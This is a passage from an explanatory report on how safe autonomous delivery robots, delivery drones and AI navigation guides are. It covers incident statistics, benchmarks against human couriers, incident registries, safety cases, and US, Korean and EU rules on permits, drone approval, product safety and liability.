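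| Tesla robotaxis | Over 380,000 miles | Zero "notable" | 1 per 127,000 miles |

Serve's hours are its daily average of 9,809 multiplied by the 91 days in the quarter. They are a poor measure of exposure to traffic because they include indoor hospital robots and time when a robot was available but standing still.

Coco's one incident was a collision with a glass bus shelter in Chicago in March 2026. The company chose the category after the event, and almost any accident can be called the first of its kind if the category is narrow enough. The bound therefore applies to collisions with bus shelters, not to injuries to pedestrians.

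Tesla's record is short enough that luck could explain it. A fleet that averaged one notable incident every 380,000 miles would have a 37 percent chance of driving that far without one (*e*⁻¹ ≈ 0.37). Companies also choose when to announce such figures, and are more likely to do so during a clean stretch than just after an accident.

Starship has by far the most exposure. If it kept up its April pace, it had made about 220 million crossings by the Tallinn collision in October 2026. Press reports and registries describe at least four collisions between its robots and road vehicles or trains, in Frisco and Tallinn in 2020, at Oregon State in 2022 and in Tallinn again in 2026. If these were the only ones, the rate would be one per 55 million crossings, with an upper bound of one per 24 million. But if only one collision in 100 appeared in these sources, there were 400, and the rate would be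 one per 550,000. Uncertainty about the number of collisions therefore matters far more here than statistical uncertainty.

The exposure figures also have problems. Starship Technologies' *Leading the world in autonomous delivery* reports 125,000 daily crossings alongside a total of 8 million deliveries. The company still reported "more than 125,000" when it reached 10 million deliveries, so the number is probably rounded or out of date.

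Amazon says its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day. If they had flown that many every day from the crane collisions in October 2025 to the Michigan accident in November 2026, they would have made about 2.5 million flights. Five Prime Air drones are known to have crashed or hit something in service during that period, which would be one per 500,000 flights. If the service was smaller at the start of the period, the true rate is higher. One person was treated for smoke inhalation, but a single case is too little to estimate an injury rate from.

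### What the totals leave out

Operators usually count their own incidents. *Autonomous Vehicles Do We Really Know The Risks* (2022) argues that driverless cars need independent, accurate reporting like aviation's, and praises California for publishing incidents online. BTW Media found no public figure for the exposure behind Serve's incidents.

Human interventions also matter, because supervisors may be partly responsible for a good safety record. Starship describes its robots as "99% autonomous", which could mean several things. If humans help at 1 percent of crossings, they help 1,250 times a day. If they drive 1 percent of the distance, they drive 22 meters of an average delivery, which may be the most dangerous part.

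Human help can also cause accidents. According to Carl Hansen, a Coco vice president, dull light made the bus shelter's glass hard for the robot's sensors to detect, and a remote operator then chose to drive through the shelter to get around a post. A useful record would therefore list each intervention with its reason and result.

An operator could detect a problem much sooner from near misses than from injuries. Suppose a fleet makes 125,000 crossings a day, with one injury per million crossings and one near miss per thousand. It would average 125 near misses a day and one injury every eight days. If an update doubled both rates, near misses would rise to about 250 the next day, but a clear change in injuries might take months to appear. The operator would still need evidence that near misses and injuries rise together. For example, an update could reduce near misses by making robots brake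 earlier for pedestrians, but also make the robots worse at reading signals.

Some harm involves no contact with the machine, as when passengers fell in Tallinn because their bus braked. Yarin and Anand (2026) argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a driverless ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything. For a sidewalk robot, a record of such incidents would include events that its impact sensor would not register, such as drivers swerving, cyclists falling while avoiding it and wheelchair users turning back.

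### Safer than what?

A robot that injures one person per million deliveries may be safer or more dangerous than the courier it replaces, so its injury rate needs to be compared with the courier's. Operators of sidewalk robots lack such a comparison, but Waymo publishes one for its driverless cars. It gives crashes per million miles for the cars and for human drivers in the same cities, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

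One version of its figures shows 92 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, a difference of 35 crashes. That implies the fleet had three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 38. Three crashes are compatible with a true average of up to 7.8, so the reduction is at least about 80 percent if the human benchmark is right. Even with this much driving, estimates for the rarest and worst outcomes have a wide margin of error.

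The size of the benefit depends on what counts as a crash. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury, while an independent study covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Reported mileage can also be inconsistent. *Waymo says it has stopped 841 injuries in 271 million autonomous miles* (Dow, 2026) gives 271 million miles in the headline but 241 million in the summary, a difference of 12 percent.

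For delivery robots, the right benchmark is a mixture of the couriers they replace:

benchmark = *s*_car × *r*_car + *s*_bike × *r*_bike + *s*_foot × *r*_foot

Each *s* is the share of deliveries that would otherwise be made by a given method, and each *r* is that method's rate of harm per delivery. According to GRASP Lab, Serve's chief executive Ali Kashani argues that each robot delivery replaces a car trip. That would make *s*_car equal to 1, which can't be right in places where couriers walk or cycle.

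The amount of evidence needed depends heavily on the share of deliveries that replace car trips. A car courier who drove the 2.2 kilometers that Starship's robots average, and crashed at the human rate in the independent study, would have about 5.6 crashes per million deliveries. A robot fleet could show that it beats that rate by completing 540,000 deliveries without a crash of similar severity. If only half the deliveries replaced car trips and the rest replaced walkers who harmed nobody, the benchmark would halve and the fleet would need 1.1 million deliveries.

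This is only a rough guide, because a car may carry several orders at once and its crashes involve much more energy than most robot collisions. The operators' figures don't include comparable rates for couriers on bicycles or on foot. A fair comparison would also count injuries to couriers, which robot delivery avoids, but it should keep them separate from injuries to bystanders, since a robot fleet could reduce total injuries while shifting risk from couriers to bystanders.

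The natural comparison for an AI guide is the same person walking with a cane or guide dog but no AI. The *InSight* trial comes closest, although it compared two versions of an assistant with Apple Maps. If each of its 21 participants walked one route with each version, they made 84 signalized crossings with the assistant. Even if no serious errors occurred, the upper bound on their rate would be one per 28 crossings. Trials of this size can reveal common problems but are too small to show that a guide is safe at a crossing.

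### Who counts incidents now?

Chicago has several sources of data on its roughly 100 robots, but together they don't provide a public incident rate. Two city departments review monthly reports from Coco and Serve, according to WBEZ (2026), and Robertson's campaign wants the city to release its data on safety and accessibility. In December 2025, the city added a category for robots to 311, its line for residents' complaints.

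Operators know how far their robots traveled, but they have a reason to interpret incidents narrowly and may never learn that a robot blocked a wheelchair user. Residents can report such an incident but not the distance traveled, and people who sign a petition against robots are not a representative sample. After the bus-shelter crashes, the two departments contacted the companies to "better understand the circumstances", according to Government Technology, so even the city relied on the operators for an explanation.

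Public registries mostly collect press reports. The AI Incident Database lists the two Chicago shelter crashes as separate incidents, each based on a single report. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that classifies news stories automatically. Its entry *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026) covers both crashes, and its entry *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026) combines Chicago with a crash in Valence. Counting entries would give two for either registry, but both OECD entries include Chicago.

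Automatic classification can also record the harm incorrectly. The summary in OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026) lists a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone, but the explanation below it refers to humanoid robots and reports no actual harm. The explanation may have come from a different article.

The Machine Record makes the quality of its evidence easier to judge. It labels its Tallinn case as established by press reporting and links the four articles behind it. But it holds no archived copies of them, so the evidence could disappear if the publishers removed their pages.

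Registries can show that a type of failure can happen, which helps engineers decide what to test. They can't be used to estimate how often failures happen, and a rise in entries may reflect more accidents, more robots or more press coverage.

Two lists can sometimes reveal how many incidents both have missed. If they find incidents independently, then:

estimated total = (incidents on list A × incidents on list B) / incidents on both

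Suppose operators report 60 collisions, residents report 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The lists contain 80 different collisions, but the estimated total is 60 × 40/20 = 120. The method would fail with two press-based registries, because the same viral video puts an incident on both. Operator reports and 311 complaints would be a better pair, if the city published enough detail to match individual incidents.

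### What other evidence can add

Simulation can quickly supply millions of trips, including ones that would be dangerous to stage. But three million simulated trips without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate only in the simulator. Field trials can test whether the simulator predicts real failures, if there are enough runs to detect a mismatch. CostNav's eight real deliveries were too few. A simulator is more convincing when it reveals a failure that engineers can reproduce on a street.

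Staged tests can reduce the exposure needed for a rare danger by splitting the risk in two:

rate of failure = how often the situation arises × chance of failure in that situation

Suppose one crossing in 10,000 has an illuminated advertisement behind the signal at night. If a robot completes 300 staged crossings of this kind without failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 percent on its chance of failure at such a crossing, with 95 percent confidence. The failure rate from this cause is then at most 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one per million crossings. Establishing the same bound from ordinary crossings would take about three million of them without a failure of this kind.

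The signals, weather and viewing angles in the tests must vary as much as they do on the streets, because 300 repetitions at one junction on one night would give little more evidence than a single test. The tests also cover only the dangers that someone thought to stage, which may not have included clear glass before the Chicago crashes.

Staged tests can check manufacturers' claims directly. Streeter (2026) writes in *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* that Serve's robots brake as hard as other sidewalk users, at roughly half the acceleration of gravity. From a top speed of 11 miles per hour, a robot braking that hard needs about 2.5 meters to stop, plus the distance it covers before it reacts. An outside tester could measure both distances with a dummy and a tape measure.

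Independent auditors could check whether an operator's counts are complete. Random samples of trips would rarely contain a serious incident, so an auditor would do better to examine every hard stop, impact signal and sudden human takeover. This requires the machine to keep the right data. The World Economic Forum (2022) describes an "ethical black box", which records a robot's inputs and the actions that followed so investigators can reconstruct an accident. Such a recorder could help settle disputes like the one in Tallinn if someone other than the operator could read it, but it would not capture a person outside its sensors' view.

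A safety case brings all this evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated operating domain. For a robot crossing roads at night, the argument might run as follows:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot reads signals correctly | Staged tests and recorded crossings | A new perception model, or an unfamiliar junction |
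| It stops for vehicles even if it misreads a signal | Braking tests and simulated traffic | Darkness that affects both checks |
| It can leave the road without remote help | Tests with the connection cut | A fault that stops the wheels |
| Incidents remain below the stated rate | Independently checked counts per crossing | Harm that nobody reports |

Safety cases can go wrong by treating several protections as independent. Kashani compares Serve's sensors to layers of Swiss cheese, in which one layer usually covers the holes in another. If three sensors each missed one obstacle in 1,000, and their failures were independent, all three would miss the same obstacle once in a billion times. In the first Chicago crash, however, all three failed at the same shelter. If one shelter in 100,000 has glass that every sensor misses, the rate of joint failure at shelters is 10,000 times higher than the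 calculation suggests.

After the crash, Serve changed its software to slow the robots near bus shelters. A good safety case would require the company to explain why this is enough, test it on clean glass and look for other places with the same problem, such as shop windows and glass doors.

Streeter describes many of the parts of a safety case. Serve identifies hazards before it enters a city, tests its robots in controlled conditions, sets thresholds for acceptable risk, and finds the root cause of an incident before returning the robot to service. Streeter also accepts that no autonomous system will have a perfect record. But the article doesn't give the thresholds or the incident rates. It could help a city official ask better questions, though not decide whether the robots are safe enough.

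## What do the rules require?

Most rules in force in December 2026 govern where a navigation agent may operate, how fast it may go and who is responsible for it. Few require tests of how well its software interprets a street. The first European safety rules written for machines that learn apply from January 2027.

### Washington's law on sidewalk robots

US states that regulate sidewalk robots usually call them personal delivery devices. Washington's law (Washington State Legislature, *Personal Delivery Devices*, 2023) covers robots that weigh less than 120 pounds empty and travel at no more than 6 miles per hour. They may use sidewalks and crosswalks. Where there is no usable sidewalk, they may go wherever pedestrians may walk, as long as the adjacent road's speed limit is below 45 miles per hour. Serve's newest robots can reach 11 miles per hour, so the law would limit them to about half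 their top speed.

The Washington State Legislature's *Pedestrian control signals* allows a robot to cross on a walk signal but not to enter the road on a steady or flashing "don't walk" signal, so it can't start during the flashing phase even if it has time to finish. The legislature's *Sidewalks, crosswalks* also requires a robot to yield to pedestrians and bicycles. The delivery robots in Seoul, which honked until people moved, might break that rule in Washington.

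The company that runs the robots has to:

- have a person controlling or monitoring each robot
- carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance
- mark each robot with an identification number and contact details
- fit brakes and, for use after dark, lights visible from 500 feet
- name an agent in the state who is responsible for traffic infractions
- report injuries, and property damage above a set amount, to local police within 48 hours

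The company shows compliance by filing a form before it starts and again every year, with a fee of $50 per robot. On the form, it confirms that it has insurance and lists the past year's incidents and infractions. The law doesn't require anyone to test whether a robot can read a signal.

It also doesn't limit how many robots one person can monitor. It defines an operator as someone with "the capability to control or monitor" a robot, which could include a supervisor who can open any robot's video but isn't watching most of them. Starship says its robots cross roads without active human supervision. That may fit the definition, though a court could read "monitor" more strictly.

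The law applies equally to learned and hand-written software. The yearly form identifies robots by number and doesn't have to name their software, so a company could replace the model that reads signals without filing anything new. The state's licensing department can ask for more information, so it could require notice of major updates.

The reports also leave out near misses, human takeovers and distance traveled, so the state can't calculate an incident rate from them. If a robot crosses on red and nobody is hurt, the state will know only if someone sees it and issues a notice of infraction. The fine can't exceed the local parking fine.

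### What cities add

Washington's robots must also follow local rules. Auburn, south of Seattle, bans them from school zones while children are present. It requires robots to stay 50 feet apart when they are on the same side of a road or in the same crosswalk. That rule would prohibit a cluster like the one in Chicago, regardless of its cause.

The San Francisco Public Works Code is much stricter. It allows robots on sidewalks only for testing, with at most three per permit and nine in the whole city. They must obey signals, stay under 3 miles per hour and have a human operator within 30 feet. They can operate only in certain industrial districts, on sidewalks that are at least six feet wide or otherwise leave room for disabled people to pass.

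A permit lasts 180 days, with up to two 90-day extensions. Every month, the company must give the city its test data and report any collisions, malfunctions, complaints and rule violations. City staff can watch a test, and penalties can reach $1,000 a day for each violation.

These limits keep the risk to pedestrians very low, but they also mean that testing produces little evidence. Nine robots each making 12 deliveries a day, about the average at Ohio State, would take 76 years to make three million deliveries. Testing under San Francisco's permits can reveal common faults, but it can't show that serious harm is rare.

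Los Angeles allows commercial fleets, but companies need a permit from the city's transport department (LADOT) and must renew it each year, under the department's *Final Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines*. According to a motion before the Los Angeles City Council (2025), the rules cover areas including speed, hours, fleet size, insurance, sidewalk access and data sharing. If a company breaks them, the Los Angeles Municipal Code lets the city suspend or revoke its permit, or reduce the number of robots it may use, which would matter far more to a large company than a parking fine.

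In October 2025, the Los Angeles City Council's *Transportation Committee Report* (2025) recommended a review of how the city enforces these rules and whether it should charge by the trip. Nearby cities are still deciding what to do. Glendale's council voted 3–2 for a moratorium (Restaurant Business, *California city presses pause on food delivery robots*), but later declined to impose one immediately and chose to develop a pilot program (Crescenta Valley Weekly, *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program*). Culver City approved a one-year pilot in August (Culver City Crossroads, *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots*, 2026).

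Chicago's pilot ends in May 2027 unless the city council extends it, according to WBEZ. The companies operate under a permit for emerging businesses, and the city's transport and consumer-protection departments jointly manage the terms, according to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council*.

Toronto banned sidewalk robots altogether. The Robot Report describes a council meeting where a city official said residents had made no complaints about the robots through the 311 line. Councilors worried that residents might not know where to complain, because no agency clearly had jurisdiction over the robots. People drove the robots remotely, so the dispute was more about sharing the sidewalk than about software quality.

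### Estonia and South Korea

Estonia amended its traffic law in 2017 to allow delivery robots. If NJORD is right that a robot's holder counts as its driver, the company has a driver's duties after an accident, even if it has nobody at the scene. The dispute over whether the robot in Tallinn "fled" could therefore have legal consequences.

South Korea, by contrast, has required outdoor robots to be tested and certified as safe before they use sidewalks since late 2023. Traffic law treats a certified robot as a pedestrian, and the company must have insurance. A certified robot can weigh up to 500 kilograms and travel at up to 15 kilometers per hour. Korea therefore allows much heavier and faster robots than Washington, but it requires more proof that they are safe.

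The certification tests include crossing at a crosswalk. Passing shows that the robot can handle the crossings in the test, which is more than Washington requires. The result is weaker evidence of how the robot would perform at unfamiliar junctions or how later versions of the model would perform.

### How the United States approves delivery drones

The ordinary US rule for small commercial drones, Part 107, covers aircraft under 55 pounds that a pilot or observer can see. Amazon's MK30 doesn't qualify because it weighs 83 pounds and flies out of their sight. Companies that deliver other people's goods beyond the pilot's sight generally need an air carrier certificate under Part 135, which also covers charter airlines. They also need exemptions from rules written for aircraft with a pilot on board.

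The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) counted seven drone operators with Part 135 certificates in 2025. To get one, a company must show the FAA that its manuals, training, maintenance and flights meet the requirements. This review is much more thorough than Washington's form for robots, but the FAA sets many of the conditions case by case.

Part 108 would replace much of this with a standard route for flights beyond the operator's sight, but it is not yet in force. The FAA sent the final rule for White House review on July 10, 2026. Its text was not public, according to Harrison (2026) in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*. The FAA missed an April deadline set by executive order and a December 7 deadline set by Congress. The rule was still under review on the morning of December 8, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part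 108 Rule*.

The August 2025 proposal indicates what the rule may require. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* describes two types of authorization, a permit and a certificate, with requirements that depend on how many people live below. Operators would have to train staff, keep records and protect their systems from cyberattack, and some staff would need a federal security check, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). These duties mostly concern the organization that flies the drone and don't set how accurately a learned model must recognize a cable or choose a landing site.

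The most disputed part of the proposal is right of way. Under certain conditions, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would have to yield to a drone. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions around airports and over the most densely populated areas. AOPA, an association of private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts. Drones would then need better onboard sensing, since a pilot can't easily yield to a small drone that is hard to see.

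Drone companies already have to report some accidents. Under Part 107, a pilot must tell the FAA within ten days about a serious injury, or about more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. Operators must notify the NTSB immediately if a drone kills or seriously injures someone, or if a drone with an airworthiness approval suffers substantial damage. A near miss with a power line may not meet any of these thresholds.

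Cities have little control over drone flights because the federal government controls the airspace, but they can regulate the land that drones take off from. In October 2026, Portland, Oregon, took a first step toward restricting delivery drones (OPB, *Portland considers moratorium on delivery drones*, 2026). The council voted 11–0, with one member absent, for a resolution requesting a moratorium on Amazon's drone facilities (Quinn, *City council votes on drone moratorium request*, 2026), but the vote did not itself ban flights.

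### A European risk assessment, step by step

In the European Union, a delivery drone operator usually needs permission from a national aviation authority. The operator's application includes a risk assessment, often done using a method called SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment).

Suppose a company wants to fly a drone 1.5 meters across at 30 meters per second over a district with 3,000 residents per square kilometer. The drone will fly 100 meters up, outside controlled airspace. Under version 2.5 of SORA, the assessment could go as follows:

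1. **Describe the operation.** The company sets out the route, aircraft, crew and emergency procedures.
2. **Score the risk to people below.** A drone of this size and speed over this many people scores 6.
3. **Subtract for protections.** The company gets one point off for showing that buildings would shelter most people, and another for a proven parachute. The score falls to 4.
4. **Classify the risk to other aircraft.** Low flight over a city outside controlled airspace starts in class c, on a scale from a to d.
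5. **Adjust for local traffic.** The company shows that few aircraft use this airspace at this height, and the authority accepts class b.
6. **Plan to avoid the remaining aircraft.** The drone might receive their position signals and descend when one comes near.
7. **Combine the two risks.** A ground score of 4 and air class b give assurance level III, on a scale from I to VI.
8. **Contain the drone.** The company shows that a fault is unlikely to carry it out of the planned area, for example over a full stadium.
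9. **Meet the safety objectives.** These cover design, maintenance, training and procedures, and the evidence must be stronger at higher levels.
10. **Submit the evidence.** The authority reviews it and decides whether to allow the flights.

Without the deductions in steps 3 and 5, the same flight would be at level V, which generally requires a certified aircraft design. The company therefore has a strong reason to claim every deduction, and the authority has to check that each one is justified. For example, a parachute can't help a drone that hits a cable just above a customer's yard, so the deduction for it could make that part of the delivery look safer than it is.

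SORA has no separate score for learned behavior. If a VLM chooses where the drone lands in an emergency, the company has to justify using the VLM under the general objectives for design and procedures, and the authority decides what evidence is enough. A company could make that decision easier by using the VLM only to reject landing sites, because the authority could then assess the rest of the landing system separately.

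### Product rules and learned behavior

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies to products sold from January 20, 2027, appears to cover most sidewalk robots. A maker normally assesses its own machine, but an independent body must assess any safety function that relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

The first question for a robot with a VLM is whether the model performs a safety function. A model that only picks the shortest route probably doesn't, but one that decides when the robot may enter a road probably does. The second is whether "self-evolving", which the regulation doesn't define, includes a model that learned before sale and no longer changes. If the term excludes such models, a maker could avoid the independent assessment by freezing the model, even one that reads signals badly.

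The regulation also requires autonomous mobile machines to let a supervisor stop them remotely or move them to a safe state. If a machine has a self-evolving safety system, it must record data on its safety decisions, and the maker must keep the data for a year.

The EU's AI Act adds further duties, on a timetable that has been moving:

- Since August 2025, suppliers of general-purpose models have had to give technical information to companies that build on them.
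- As adopted in 2024, the Act applies its "high-risk" duties to AI in products such as machinery from August 2027.
- In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to delay those product duties until as late as August 2028.

On either timetable, the high-risk duties don't yet apply to a robot sold in December 2026. They will include risk management, logging, human oversight and tests of accuracy. Makers will also have to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. But the Act, as adopted, treats AI in a machine as high-risk only if the AI is a safety component and the machine needs an independent assessment. Whether both sets of rules apply could therefore depend on the meaning of "self-evolving". Drones mostly fall outside these duties because EU aviation law covers them separately.

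Technical standards give makers a more detailed way to show that a product is safe. They are voluntary unless a law, permit or contract requires them.

| Standard | What it covers | What it has on learned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Personal care robots, such as mobile servants and robots that carry people | Treats wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard to reduce, but is older than VLMs |
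| ISO 4448 | Robots in public areas such as sidewalks, in several parts | Concerns how robots should behave around people, not how to test a model |
| UL 3300 | Service and consumer robots | Mainly covers physical hazards such as fire, electric shock and moving parts |

A robot could meet the requirements for its battery, brakes and wheels and still drive into traffic. Research benchmarks test some of what the standards leave out. *RT-Safe* drew on ISO 13482 for its collision category and on Washington's law for its traffic rules. A regulator could adopt such a test, but would have to keep the routes secret so that makers couldn't train their robots on them.

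### When is an AI guide a medical device?

What the rules require depends mainly on what the maker says the product is for. Under EU law, medical devices include products intended to compensate for a disability. Glasses sold to help blind people avoid obstacles could fit that definition, while a general assistant that describes whatever is in view probably wouldn't, even if both use the same model.

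Under US law, too, whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended use. The FDA, which regulates medical devices, puts electronic vision aids in its lowest risk class. These aids turn images into sound or touch for people with impaired vision, and makers generally don't need the FDA's clearance before selling them. So even if an AI guide counts as a medical device, it may be sold without anyone having checked its advice at a street crossing.

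In US law, "assistive technology" covers almost any product that helps a disabled person do something, including an ordinary phone. The label can matter for funding, but it doesn't mean the product has passed a safety test.

Makers use their terms to try to limit what users can expect. OpenAI warns in its terms that its models' output may be wrong and that users shouldn't rely on it as their only source of truth. ChatGPT's live video feature also showed a warning against using it for navigation. Such warnings may help keep a product out of the medical category, because they are evidence of what the maker intended. They are less convincing if the maker also advertises the product to blind people as a way to get around.

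Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can't use contract terms to exclude liability for injuries caused by a defective product.

It is less clear whether wrong advice counts as a defect. The directive covers software, but its preamble excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. An injured user would argue that the guide is software that failed at its task. The maker might reply that the guide only provided information. Courts have not yet settled whether AI guides count as software or information under the directive.

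### Who pays when a robot misreads a signal?

Suppose a robot in an EU city mistakes an illuminated advertisement for a green signal and enters a crossing on red. A bus brakes, and a passenger falls and breaks a wrist. The passenger could have a claim against four parties:

| Party | Main ground for a claim | Likely defense |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | It sent the robot to a crossing it should have known was confusing, or supervised it badly | It took reasonable care |
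| Robot maker | The robot was defective | The robot was as safe as people could expect |
| Model supplier | Its model was a defective component | The maker used the model for a task it wasn't meant for |
| City | It allowed an advertisement that made the signal hard to read | Human pedestrians could read the signal |

**The operator** is the most obvious party to hold liable. National law decides whether the passenger has to prove that the operator was careless. Earlier complaints about the crossing would help to prove carelessness, as would records showing that supervisors often had to step in there. A company that both builds and runs its robots, as Starship does, could be liable as both maker and operator.

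**The maker** is liable under the Product Liability Directive without proof of carelessness. The passenger has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused an injury. This could be hard without access to the software, so a court can order the maker to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the maker refuses. A court can also presume a defect if one is likely but the case is too technically complex for the passenger to prove.

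The directive also requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale. If the maker's own update introduced the fault, the maker can't avoid liability by showing that the robot was safe when sold.

The model supplier can be liable as the maker of a component, since the directive treats software as a product. If the supplier's terms prohibit safety-critical use, the robot maker may be unable to recover its costs from the supplier. But the passenger never agreed to those terms and can still claim full compensation from the robot maker.

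**The city** may be partly to blame for where it allowed the advertisement. Under the directive, this doesn't reduce what the maker owes the passenger, though the maker may be able to recover some of the money from the city afterward. A permit can instead require the maker to cover the city's liability. San Francisco, for example, makes robot companies cover any claims against the city that arise from their tests.

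The new directive applies only to products that makers put on the market after December 9, 2026. The robot in the Tallinn collision of October 2026 falls under the older rules, which date from 1985 and don't mention software. For some years, two robots running the same model on the same street could fall under different liability rules because they were sold at different times.

The passenger's position would be different in Washington, where the robot company's agent would be responsible for the traffic infraction, but the law on delivery robots doesn't settle who owes compensation. That would depend on the state's general law on negligence and defective products.

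The required insurance might also be too small. If nine passengers shared $100,000, each would get about $11,000. One serious injury costs $261,200, according to the US road-safety estimates that CostNav uses. A large company could pay the rest itself, but a small one might not be able to.
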